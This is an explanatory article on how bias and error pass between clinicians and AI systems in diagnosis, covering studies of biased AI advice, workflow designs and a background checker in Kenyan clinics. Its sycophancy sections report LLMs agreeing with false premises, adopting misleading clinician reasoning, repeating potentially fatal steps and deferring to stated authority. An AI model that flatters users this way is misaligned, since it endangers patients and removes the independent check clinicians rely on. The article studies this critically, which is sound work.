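The purpose of a test is much harder to guess when actors pose as patients. Fiscella, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Is physician implicit bias associated with differences in care by patient race*, sent Black and White actors, unannounced, to 96 primary care physicians and cancer specialists. The actors all described uncontrolled pain from lung cancer that had spread to the bone. These visits are much closer to real care than a vignette is, but each one takes up an appointment, so few hospitals could collect enough visits to detect a modest difference.

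### Equal treatment rates and unequal errors

A system can pass a paired-case test and still be unsafe. For example, a model that sent every patient home would give the same answer regardless of the patient's demographic label, but it would miss every heart attack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats accuracy and stability across demographic labels as separate properties of an LLM.

A system can also pass this test and still be biased. A risk score that never receives the patient's race will give the same result for two versions of a case that differ only in race, yet it could produce the kind of disparity that Obermeyer and colleagues found. To detect this, a hospital has to compare the score's errors among real patients in each group.

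Comparing treatment rates is not enough. In this invented example, a hospital treats 15% of men and 15% of women with chest pain for a heart attack:

| | Men (1,000) | Women (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Having a heart attack | 100 | 100 |
| Having a heart attack and treated | 90 | 60 |
| Not having a heart attack but treated | 60 | 90 |
| All treated | 150 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |

The hospital misses 10 heart attacks in men and 40 in women, but it also treats more women who don't need it, so the totals are equal and the difference doesn't show. One of the IAT studies in FitzGerald and Hurst's review found a related problem. The 287 physicians in the study diagnosed coronary artery disease more often in Black patients than in White patients but were equally likely to give both groups clot-dissolving drugs, so Black patients got less treatment relative to their diagnoses.

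Unequal treatment rates can be correct. If 10% of men and 5% of women are having a heart attack, a hospital that makes no mistakes will treat men at twice the rate of women.

It is usually impossible to make every error rate equal across groups, because alarms are less reliable when a condition is rarer. Suppose an AI system has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80% in both sexes. At the heart attack rates given above, which are lower in women, one in three alarms would be correct for men, but fewer than one in five for women. Making the alarms equally reliable would require different sensitivities or specificities. For a condition as dangerous as a heart attack, it makes sense to compare sensitivity first, then check that no group gets too many false alarms.

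These comparisons need a lot of data. With 100 heart attacks in each group, the margin of error for the women's sensitivity is about 10 percentage points, which is small enough to establish a gap of 30 points but not one of 5. For a minority with 10 heart attacks in the records, the margin is about 30 points. Finding no significant difference in such a group is weak evidence that the system works equally well for that group, so the hospital has to keep collecting data once the system is in use. The results also look better than they should for any group whose heart attacks doctors tend to miss, because the records list some of those patients as healthy.

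Exam-style questions allow larger samples but are further from clinical practice. Young and Matthews cite FairMedQA, a set of 4,806 question pairs in which only the patient's demographic details differ. Twelve LLMs tested on it showed accuracy gaps of 3 to 19 percentage points between demographic groups.

### Physicians with GPT-4 and two different patients

All of these tests examine clinicians or AI systems separately. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested them together. The researchers randomly assigned 50 American physicians to watch a video of a patient with chest pain, played from the same script by either a White man or a Black woman. The physicians answered four multiple-choice questions on triage, risk and treatment, and could change each answer after seeing advice from GPT-4.

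| Patient in the video | Correct before GPT-4's advice | Correct after GPT-4's advice |
|---|---|---|
| White man | 47% | 65% |
| Black woman | 63% | 80% |

The improvement was almost the same in both groups, and Goh and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 improved accuracy without introducing or worsening bias. GPT-4 also left the existing gap of about 16 points between the groups almost unchanged.

The gap is puzzling because it favours the Black woman. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* (Centola, Guilbeault and colleagues, 2021) had used the same videos in an earlier experiment and found bias in physicians' answers. Goh and colleagues suggest that the physicians in their own study may have behaved differently because a researcher was watching, or that bias in medical decisions is not consistent. Another possible explanation is that physicians responded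 to the way one actor described the symptoms, since each patient group had a single actor. Race and sex also changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

The trial is too small to show that the AI helped both patients equally. If individual physicians' gains varied with a standard deviation of one question, which is a guess, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 14 percentage points. GPT-4 could then have helped one patient noticeably more than the other without the trial detecting it.

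The advice was unlikely to differ by the patient's race or sex. For the first two questions, every physician saw the same prepared answer, whichever patient was in the video. For the other two, physicians could question GPT-4 freely, but the researchers had checked and found that its suggestions for this case did not depend on the patient's stated race or sex. The trial therefore tested whether physicians use the same advice differently for different patients, but could not test whether they notice when an AI system gives worse advice for one of them.

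## How bias and error pass between clinician and AI

Physicians' review can make inequality larger if they are less likely to notice an AI system's mistakes in the group of patients that already gets worse advice. In an invented example, 1,000 patients in group A and 1,000 in group B have the same disease. The AI misses the disease in 10% of group A and 20% of group B. Clinicians who review its output catch half of the misses in group A but only 30% in group B, where the disease looks less like the textbook description.

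| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI misses | 100 (10%) | 200 (20%) | 2 |
| Clinicians catch | 50 | 60 | |
| Both miss | 50 (5%) | 140 (14%) | 2.8 |

The review helped both groups, and the gap between their rates of missed diagnosis shrank from 10 percentage points to 9. But a sick patient in group B is now 2.8 times as likely to go undiagnosed as one in group A, up from twice as likely. Both comparisons are accurate, so a hospital can make the review look fair or unfair by reporting only one.

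The AI in this example is biased on its own, so testing it alone would give some warning. But care shared by clinicians and an AI can be biased even when neither is biased alone. Suppose unaided clinicians miss 20% of disease cases in both group A and group B, the AI misses 10% in both, and patients get treatment if either detects the disease. If their errors are independent in group A, together they miss 2% of cases there. If every case the AI misses in group B is one the clinicians also miss, together they miss 10%. The clinicians and the AI would each pass a test for equal error rates, yet patients with the disease in group B would go untreated five times as often.

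This arithmetic still assumes that the clinician and the AI judge as they would alone. In practice each can change the other's answer.

### Clinicians who follow a biased AI

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023. They showed 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, including a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and an AI model rated the same possibilities. Some of the models were deliberately biased, including one that gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or older.

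According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations of the AI's predictions and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps, like those in Rainey's study of radiographers. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the resulting accuracy, which was 73% when the clinicians had no AI:

| | Prediction only | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AI | 75.9% | 77.4% |
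| Biased AI | 61.7% | 63.9% |

Biased predictions lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, and the heatmaps reduced that loss by only about two points, which could be due to chance. This matters for regulation because the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic transparent so that clinicians can review it.

For the model that relied on age, the heatmaps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting areas outside the lungs, such as bones whose density changes with age. But a heatmap shows which areas influenced a prediction and doesn't explain why they did. A clinician had to realise that bone density indicates age, and that the model was using age as a sign of pneumonia. Two thirds of the participants didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, so most had little reason to look for such a bias. A clinician who recognised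 it would know only to disregard the prediction, and would still have to make the diagnosis unaided.

Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

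Jabbour's comparison shows that biased advice makes clinicians less accurate, but not whether they follow a systematic error more readily than a random one. It also doesn't measure the gap between patient groups. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, cite an experiment on mental health emergencies that comes closer to measuring whether people adopt the bias in the advice they receive. Participants made unbiased decisions without advice, but biased recommendations strongly influenced both experts and non-experts.

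### Bias that outlasts the AI

Switching off a biased system may not undo its influence. Vicente and Matute invented a disease and an AI system to diagnose it. Participants classified pictures of tissue as positive or negative depending on whether dark or light cells were more common. Some participants also saw the AI's label, which was right for 50 of 60 pictures but wrong for all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells.

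In an experiment, 199 people recruited online judged pictures of dark and light cells, some with help from an AI that mislabelled one particular mix of the two. People with the AI misjudged 35% of the pictures with that mix, compared with 6% for people without it. After the researchers switched the AI off, the first group still misjudged 18%, compared with 5% in the group that had never had it. The first group also leaned towards the AI's mistaken answer on pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, a mix the AI had never labelled.

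In the next experiment, practising alone first did not protect participants. Those who began without the AI misjudged 7% of the critical pictures, then 37% once the AI was on. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37%, then 33% after it was turned off. About 81% of participants noticed that the AI made mistakes, so awareness alone did not prevent the effect.

Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have stopped looking closely and needed time to start again, or that they may have learned the AI's wrong rule. The first effect should fade quickly, but the second could last. The small drop in the last experiment supports the second explanation, but participants worked without the AI for only 40 pictures, too few to show what happens over months. The participants were also not clinicians, and a radiologist with twenty years of experience has more knowledge to rely on than someone who learned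 the task minutes earlier.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites one case study from medicine, in which a group of clinicians changed how they made decisions after repeated exposure to an AI model's predictions. The researchers who reported the case thought the clinicians had intuitively picked up the model's criteria, though other causes are possible. Such learning would be welcome if the model were good.

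The 2026 experiments also tested a cheap precaution, a message that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. These are the error rates on the critical pictures in the last experiment, which had 243 participants:

| | AI on | After the AI was off |
|---|---|---|
| AI without a warning | 35% | 24% |
| AI with a warning | 32% | 15% |
| Never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

The warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. It may have reduced the bias that remained afterwards, but the difference between 24% and 15% was not statistically significant. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, the warning had a clearer benefit in both phases. A hospital could reasonably add such a warning, but could not rely on it to protect patients.

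### AI systems that follow the clinician

An LLM's answer depends on everything in the conversation, including the user's opinions. A doctor who types "I think this is reflux, do you agree?" gives the LLM a suggested answer along with the facts. Researchers use the term sycophancy for an LLM's tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, attribute it partly to training that rewards LLMs for being helpful.

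Their own test used requests with a false premise, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand name for the same drug. GPT-4 and GPT-4o complied with all 50 requests, although earlier work had shown that the models could match the brand and generic names almost perfectly. When the prompt permitted refusal and included a reminder to recall the facts first, they rejected 94% of the requests and gave the right reason. So the models could identify the false premise but didn't do so by default. These models are now old, and the reminder is hard to generalise because whoever writes it has to know which fact the user has got wrong.

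A clinician's mistaken reasoning is harder to recognise than a mix-up of drug names. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to 21 configurations of eight LLMs. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case alone, then did so again after seeing either an expert's reasoning, which included the right diagnosis, or a misleading version that left it out. Lopez and colleagues told the models to do their own analysis.

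Misleading reasoning made the models 5.4 percentage points less likely, on average, to list the correct diagnosis. Expert reasoning made them 20.4 points more likely to do so, but some of that gain came from models repeating a diagnosis they had been shown. The effect of misleading reasoning varied widely between models. GPT-4o lost 29.8 points, GPT-5 lost 10.4 points without extended reasoning and 1.7 to 4.4 points with more reasoning, and Gemini 3 Pro lost almost nothing.

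The misleading version also contained bad next steps, which physicians had graded by potential harm. On average, the models repeated 32.1% of the steps graded as potentially fatal. This fell to 5.3% when Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs, though this filter would presumably also discard some good ideas that a model produces only occasionally. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain also restored accuracy in the three models tested, without losing the benefit of expert reasoning. A doctor who is confidently wrong won't say they are uncertain, so the software would have to add that statement to every question.

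A 5-point loss of accuracy sounds tolerable, but accuracy understates the problem for a system whose job is to provide a second opinion. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, the clinician errs in 200 and the AI in 100, and both are wrong in 20. Suppose the clinician now states an answer first, and the AI switches to it in 30% of their disagreements:

| | AI judges independently | AI sees the clinician's answer |
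|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 870 |
| Only the AI right | 180 | 126 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 74 |

The AI loses only 3 percentage points of accuracy, because it also adopts some of the clinician's correct answers. But cases where both are wrong nearly quadruple, and in each of them the clinician sees the AI agree.

Models also seem to defer most to clinicians, whose work they are supposed to check. *ROUNDS* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had seven models diagnose 1,035 cases, then gave them a wrong diagnosis attributed to either experienced clinicians or neighbours with no medical training. Final accuracy was lower for all seven models when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians rather than neighbours, by 4.6 to 38.2 percentage points. In a check on GPT-5-mini that changed only the description of the source, accuracy was 64.9% with clinicians and 71.8% with neighbours. The effect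 was particularly large in models built for medicine. On one set of skin cases, Med42-70B's final accuracy was 14.1% with clinicians and 71.7% with neighbours.

Some deference to an experienced clinician is reasonable because the clinician's opinion is evidence, especially for models that averaged only 57% accuracy when they had to name a diagnosis without a list of options. But a model whose accuracy drops from about 70% to 14% after one unsupported opinion is deferring too much. Most of the seven models were small, and GPT-5-mini ran with minimal reasoning, so the largest effects probably don't apply to the leading systems of late 2026.

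Patients' opinions can have the same effect. *The Patient Is Always Right? (2026)* shows a conversation in which a patient's belief in an invented disease, "Vorliera syndrome", displaced a model's correct first choice within one turn. This single example does not show how often that happens.

A clinician can steer an LLM without stating an opinion. *CLIMB (2026)* tested consultations in which the patient had two equally severe conditions. GPT-5.6 identified the condition whose findings came first about twice as often as the other. A doctor who suspects reflux in the woman with chest pain might start with the burning sensation and mention the sweating last, or leave it out. If doctors do this more often for women, the AI will give women worse advice even if it treats identical descriptions the same way. A paired-case test can't detect this, because both versions of the case use the same description.

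### Advice accepted for some patients and not others

Clinicians could also turn fair advice into unfair care by accepting it more often when it fits what they expect of a patient group. Suppose an AI system correctly raises the alarm for 90 of 100 heart attacks in men and 90 of 100 in women. Doctors who think of heart attacks as a male disease act on 90% of these alarms for men and 70% for women. If they catch none of the heart attacks the AI misses, they treat 81 of the men and 63 of the women, even though the AI's sensitivity is the same for both sexes.

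This is plausible, since the studies of implicit bias found that some doctors judge identical symptoms differently in men and women. But clinical evidence that doctors accept advice selectively is weak. Goh and Bunning's video trial, in which physicians got largely the same GPT-4 advice for both patients, found no sign of this but was too small to rule it out. Jabbour's study and the tissue experiments don't answer this question, because they tested whether people follow biased advice, not whether they apply fair advice unequally.

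Unequal acceptance rates in a hospital's logs wouldn't prove that doctors favor advice that fits a stereotype. Where heart attacks are rarer in women, a careful doctor would reject more of the alarms for women. A better test would give doctors the same advice for matched cases that differ only in the patient's group. Some of the advice would fit the stereotype and some would contradict it, and each kind would be right in some cases and wrong in others. If doctors do favor advice that fits the stereotype, they will follow "low risk" too readily for women and "high risk" too reluctantly, whether or not the advice is right. Detecting a difference between 90% and 80% acceptance would take about 200 decisions per group for each kind of advice, and more if each doctor contributes several.

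### Errors that return as training data

Developers often train AI systems on past diagnoses, which clinicians increasingly make with the help of AI. Jenna Wiens, one of Jabbour's co-authors, gives the example of a model trained on records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. If clinicians rely on that model, they will miss heart failure in more women, and the next dataset will include those errors too.

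The two-group example shows what this does to the records. The AI found 900 of the sick patients in group A and 800 in group B, and clinicians added 50 and 60. The hospital therefore records 950 people in group A and 860 in group B as having the disease, and lists the other 50 and 140 as healthy. If it audits the AI against these records, it will count only the misses that clinicians caught:

| | Group A | Group B | Ratio of B to A |
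|---|---|---|---|
| AI's true miss rate | 10% | 20% | 2 |
| AI's miss rate according to the records | 50 of 950 (5.3%) | 60 of 860 (7.0%) | 1.3 |

The audit hides most of the difference between the groups, because clinicians catch a smaller share of the AI's errors in group B.

A replacement system that learned to reproduce these records perfectly would miss 5% of the disease in group A and 14% in group B. The old AI missed more, so feedback from shared decisions doesn't necessarily make each new system worse. But the patients still missed would be those whom neither the clinicians nor the old AI recognised, and clinicians may catch few of them the second time. The new system would also score 100% against the records, so the hospital would have no sign of the missed cases.

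The inequality would grow if the replacement required stronger evidence in group B because of the lower recorded rate there, or if clinicians became less watchful because the system seemed perfect. Laboratory work suggests that people can contribute to such a feedback loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people who repeatedly interact with biased AI become more biased themselves. So there is evidence for separate parts of the loop, but demonstrating the whole loop in medicine would require following a hospital through at least two generations of software, with an independent way of knowing who was ill.

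A hospital can get some of that independent information by retesting a random sample of patients whom both the clinician and the AI cleared. Suppose each group also contains 9,000 healthy people, all correctly cleared. Retesting 1,000 cleared patients per group would find about 6 missed cases in group A and 15 in group B, barely enough to show that the groups differ. Finding those 21 or so patients would take 2,000 extra tests, which is easier to justify for a blood test than for a biopsy. Recording what the AI advised, and whether the clinician saw that advice before deciding, costs much less. These records can't reveal the missed cases, but developers can use them to identify which diagnoses an earlier system may have influenced before training the next system on those diagnoses.

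## Workflows in which clinician and AI judge the same case

When a clinician and an AI system judge the same case, the hospital can choose when each sees the other's answer and what happens if they disagree. These choices affect how many errors pass from one to the other. Four designs each target a different weakness:

| Design | Weakness it targets | Main cost | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
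| Both answer separately, then compare | Each copies the other's errors | Clinicians' time | Indirect, from a trial with 70 clinicians |
| Prompt when they disagree | Clinicians settle disagreements carelessly | Frequent interruptions | An online trial with 96 physicians |
| Warning on doubtful advice | Clinicians accept wrong advice | Extra AI checks and some false reassurance | A trial with 72 physicians |
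| Background check | Clinicians' own errors, especially omissions | Alerts that clinicians have to read | Two large studies in Kenyan clinics |

Only the background check has evidence from real patients. The other trials used written cases.

### Who answers first

If a screen shows "low risk" before the doctor has met the patient, an obvious remedy is to have the doctor answer first. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), tested whether the order matters. They instructed GPT-4 to act as a diagnostic partner. In the AI-first group, clinicians pasted in a vignette and read the AI's diagnoses and next steps before writing their own. In the AI-second group, clinicians wrote their answers using conventional resources, pasted them in with the vignette, read the AI's analysis, and then kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the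 system could also produce a table of agreements and disagreements, with a short critique of each diagnosis.

The 70 American physicians had an hour to complete up to six vignettes. The vignettes and scoring came from Goh and Gallo's 2024 trial, in which access to ordinary GPT-4 chat made little difference.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| Clinicians with AI second | 82% |
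| Clinicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The AI's own score is 90% in the paper's abstract but 87% in its results section. The discussion gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably that median rounded and the 87% an average. The clinicians' scores are averages, so 87% is the fairer comparison, though it is based on only 30 answers, five per vignette. Neither group of clinicians scored above 87%, so the trial does not show complementarity.

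Compared with conventional resources, scores were 9.9 percentage points higher with AI first (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15) and 6.8 points higher with AI second (4.0 to 9.6). Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement over the 2024 trial to their collaborative design. Experience may also have helped, since only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in 2024. The 75% is the AI-second group's score before they saw the AI's analysis, so their rise to 82% may include gains from looking at the case again.

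The AI-first order scored 3 points higher than the other order (−1.7 to 7.6), in a trial planned to detect a difference of 10. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, it scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). This is some evidence for letting the AI answer first when it is good. But the researchers planted no wrong advice, and an AI that scores 87% gives clinicians few chances to be misled, so the trial provides little evidence about automation bias.

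The AI's analysis sometimes made answers worse. In the AI-second group, the score out of four for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 (8%). Eleven of the 12 fell by a single point, while 29 of the 52 rose by two or more. The gains outweigh the losses on a test, but the effect on patients would depend on what the lost points were for, since one point could be a redundant scan or a missed heart attack.

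### Hiding each answer from the other

Having the clinician answer first protects the clinician's judgment from the AI's influence, but in this trial it let the clinician's answers influence the AI. The text given to GPT-4 included those answers, and although GPT-4 was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering them, it evidently did not. Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 58 cases from two of the vignettes and found that all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's "independent" list in 48% of the AI-second cases, compared with 3% of the AI-first cases, where GPT-4 had seen only the vignette. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

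Some of this overlap may be harmless, because a model might list a clinician's diagnosis to comment on it. But the AI's list had only five places, so three repeated diagnoses left only two places for anything the clinician had not thought of. Nearly all participants also said that the AI's recommendations made them more confident in their own diagnoses. For many in the AI-second group, that added confidence may have come partly from the AI repeating what they had already told it.

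The invented example of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, with 200 errors by the clinician and 100 by the AI, shows what is lost if whoever sees the other's answer first adopts it in 30% of their disagreements:

| | Cases in which they agree | Both wrong | Share of agreements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's answer | 740 | 20 | 2.7% |
| Clinician sees the AI's answer | 818 | 44 | 5.4% |
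| AI sees the clinician's answer | 818 | 74 | 9.0% |

The clinician in the middle row makes 170 errors instead of 200, so a hospital that looks only at accuracy would approve of showing the AI's answer early. But agreement is now weaker evidence that the answer is right, and the hospital has 78 fewer disagreements to alert it to a possible mistake.

To get independent judgments, the software has to hide each party's answer from the other. It can send the case to the AI as soon as the test results arrive and store the reply without showing it to the doctor. The doctor then enters a diagnosis and plan, which the software locks before showing both answers. If an LLM writes the comparison, it should do so in a separate conversation, so that the stored reply can't change. The AI-second workflow would have needed only one extra request, containing the vignette alone, to make the judgments independent.

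The main drawback is the time it takes the doctor. Cases took an average of 688 seconds in the AI-second group and 631 in the AI-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. When Everett and colleagues left out six participants who had not followed the instructions, the gap grew to 92 seconds. If the gap were the same in an emergency department, a doctor who saw 40 patients would need about an extra hour. A hospital might therefore require separate answers only when a missed diagnosis would be dangerous, such as when deciding whether to send home someone with chest pain.

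A clinician who writes the description that the AI reads can steer the AI even when the answers are hidden, because the choice and order of symptoms can affect an LLM's answer. Everyone in the trial worked from a finished vignette. In a real clinic, giving the AI the original tracing, the blood results and the patient's own account would prevent some of this steering.

### Prompts when the two disagree

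In most trials so far, clinicians choosing between their own answer and the AI's have chosen worse than they could have. Liu and Wu, in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026), tried to improve the choice by changing who is responsible for it. In their online experiment, licensed physicians in China gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each of ten vignettes. After each diagnosis, they saw GPT-5.2's diagnosis and reasoning. If the two diagnoses matched, they went on to the next case, and if not, the system gave them the option to revise their own.

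A control group got no statement about responsibility. Another group read that the physician was fully responsible, and a third read that the physician and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The "dynamic" group got cues about responsibility when its members disagreed with the AI.

| Group (24 physicians each) | Final diagnosis correct |
|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
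| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% |

The dynamic group scored 12.5 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7). Telling physicians that they alone were responsible made no measurable difference, which counts against the idea that the threat of blame is enough to make people check. The equal group's lower score could be due to chance.

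It's unclear what helped the dynamic group. Liu and Wu credit the timing of the cue, but physicians in the other two groups with statements also saw a group-specific prompt before submitting a final answer. The prompts differed in wording as well as timing, and the article does not print the wording, so a hospital couldn't copy the dynamic group's prompt. A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same sentence, either once at the start or at each disagreement.

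The pattern of revisions is also puzzling. Physicians in the equal and dynamic groups both changed their diagnoses more often than the control group, yet the equal group scored lowest and the dynamic group highest. Changing to GPT-5.2's answer should have helped both groups if it was nearly always right. If it was often wrong, the dynamic group must have been much better at recognizing its errors. Liu and Wu do not report how often it was right, so readers can't calculate either reliance rate or check whether the 71.7% was above or below the AI's own score.

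The confidence figures look too good. The dynamic group's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.040 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.150 for the control group. With only ten cases each, even well-calibrated physicians who get seven in ten right would typically show a gap of nearly 0.1 by chance. The group sizes are odd too. A computer assigned 105 physicians by simple randomisation, and the researchers excluded nine who failed attention checks. All four groups ended up with exactly 24 physicians, which would happen in about one in 900 such trials. The platform may have kept recruiting until each group was full, but the article does not describe this.

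The vignettes came from the question bank of China's national licensing examination, which limits how far the result applies to patients. An exam question has one correct answer and contains the facts needed to find it, but a real patient may have two diseases, and nobody may have asked about the decisive fact. The LLM may also have been trained on these questions or very similar ones. Software can easily check whether two exam answers match. In a hospital, it would have to treat "acid reflux" and "gastro-oesophageal reflux disease" as agreeing, but "chest pain, probably reflux" and "possible heart attack" as disagreeing.

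Liu and Wu also registered their trial late, after they had collected data. Researchers normally enter a trial in a public registry before it starts and state which outcomes they will measure, so that they can't later pick the ones that turned out well. Liu and Wu did file a plan on AsPredicted, a website for registering study plans, before collecting data. The journal's editor granted an exception because the risk of bias seemed low, but advised readers to assess claims about the main outcomes carefully. If the earlier plan matches the article, it removes much of the worry about selective reporting.

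In the invented example, even a perfect prompt would interrupt the clinician in all 260 disagreements but would never appear in the 20 cases where both are wrong. Liu and Wu say physicians might stop paying attention to the cues over time.

### Warnings about doubtful advice

A warning can draw a clinician's attention to AI advice that is likely to be wrong. Qazi's second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, appeared as a preprint in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a traffic light. Reviewers who did not know which group each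 physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning, and the group with warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

If the warnings helped only on the three cases with planted errors, the gain on those cases was about 15 points. If they also made physicians doubt correct advice in the other three, the gain was larger, but it came with some under-reliance on ChatGPT. The trial can't separate the effects of the two parts of the warning, though the traffic light seems more likely to have helped, because a benchmark score describes ChatGPT's usual performance and is falsely reassuring when half the advice is wrong.

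A warning attached to the advice also reaches only the clinicians who read the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in Qazi's first trial consulted ChatGPT.

The rating is the average confidence of three LLMs in the recommendation. According to the trial's protocol, they are Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. One of them also made the recommendation, so the check is less independent than it would be with three outside models.

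The trial probably overstated how well the raters would perform in use. People had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's text, so none of the raters, including GPT-5.1, was especially likely to make the same errors. In a hospital, the dangerous errors are those the LLM makes itself, and whatever caused them may well lead a copy of the same LLM to approve them.

Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice in 100 of 1,000 cases, and each of three raters misses 20 of those errors. If their misses are independent, all three approve the same wrong advice in about one case (100 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose all three miss the same 15 errors because they learned the same wrong thing, such as an outdated guideline that appears often in their training data. Each rater still misses 20 errors, so testing them separately gives the same results as before, but all three now approve the same wrong advice in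 at least 15 cases.

Advice with a green light would still be more reliable than advice without a rating. If the raters never reject correct advice, about 15 of 915 approved recommendations are wrong, or 1.6%, compared with 10% of all recommendations. But doctors would reasonably learn to trust the green light, and the 15 wrong recommendations would have one too.

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) provides direct evidence that LLMs can agree on wrong answers. Qwen3-8B, a small LLM, answered each question in several sets of medical questions eight times. On MedQA, a set of licensing-exam questions, all eight answers matched on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The rate is probably much lower for Qazi's raters, because single answers from three companies' leading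 models have less in common than eight answers from one small model. Wu and colleagues' finding that LLMs improve plans more when they review those written by another company's model is consistent with this.

Wang and colleagues also tried a remedy, software that searches for documents supporting a different answer, shows them to the model and asks it to answer again. The model changed 14.0% to 26.5% of its wrong unanimous answers, depending on the question set, and 3.3% to 5.5% of its right ones. This helps, but most of the wrong answers remained. Together with a check on whether the eight explanations supported one another, the software lowered the error rate on unanimous MedQA answers to 9.0%. However, the combined system declined to answer almost half of those questions, which a clinician would then have to decide without the AI.

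### A checker in the background

The designs so far help clinicians use advice they are already looking at. A background checker instead looks for mistakes in the clinician's work. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, developed one called AI Consult, which uses GPT-4o. Most patients there see a clinical officer, a practitioner with a three-year diploma, who often has no senior colleague to consult.

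*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that sends the electronic record so far to an LLM whenever the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the notes, diagnosis or medications. The LLM returns a colour and a reason for it. Green means no concerns, yellow is a warning that the clinician can choose to open, and red is a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. Even after a red warning, the clinician can leave everything unchanged.

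Penda worked out many of the details by trial and error. Clinicians had to press a button to use an earlier version, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. Penda considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take it back. There were too many red alerts about incomplete histories, so Penda had to loosen the threshold for them. Penda also found that a green tick was necessary, because without it clinicians waited to see whether an alert was coming.

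The tick removes the ambiguity of a silent checker, but it does not mean the care was right. Physicians who later reviewed the records found treatment errors in 68% of visits whose last treatment alert was red and in 34% of those whose last treatment alert was green.

A checker also has to see the work it is checking, so it may defer to the clinician's diagnosis, as GPT-4 did in Everett's trial. A partial solution is to have the LLM list possible diagnoses from the history and test results before the clinician enters one, then compare the list with the clinician's diagnosis.

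### Fewer errors in the records

Penda gave AI Consult to about half of its clinicians from January to April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared visits with and without it, 39,849 in all. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had the AI, rated the records of 5,666 of these visits. In the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

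In the first month, with the software alone, treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could be due to chance. Clinicians left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same share as in the comparison group, whose alerts the software recorded but did not display. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians, and told each clinician how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with that of their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the AI and stayed at 40% among those without. The benefit is therefore due to AI Consult and the coaching together.

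The physicians rated the clinicians' written records, and an LLM that asks for missing details will improve those records even where the care stays the same. Pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data.

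OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians who rated the visits and took part in the analysis. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI, and most of the others worked for Penda. These ties made an independent trial that measured patient outcomes especially valuable, although they don't make the results wrong.

### No clear change for patients

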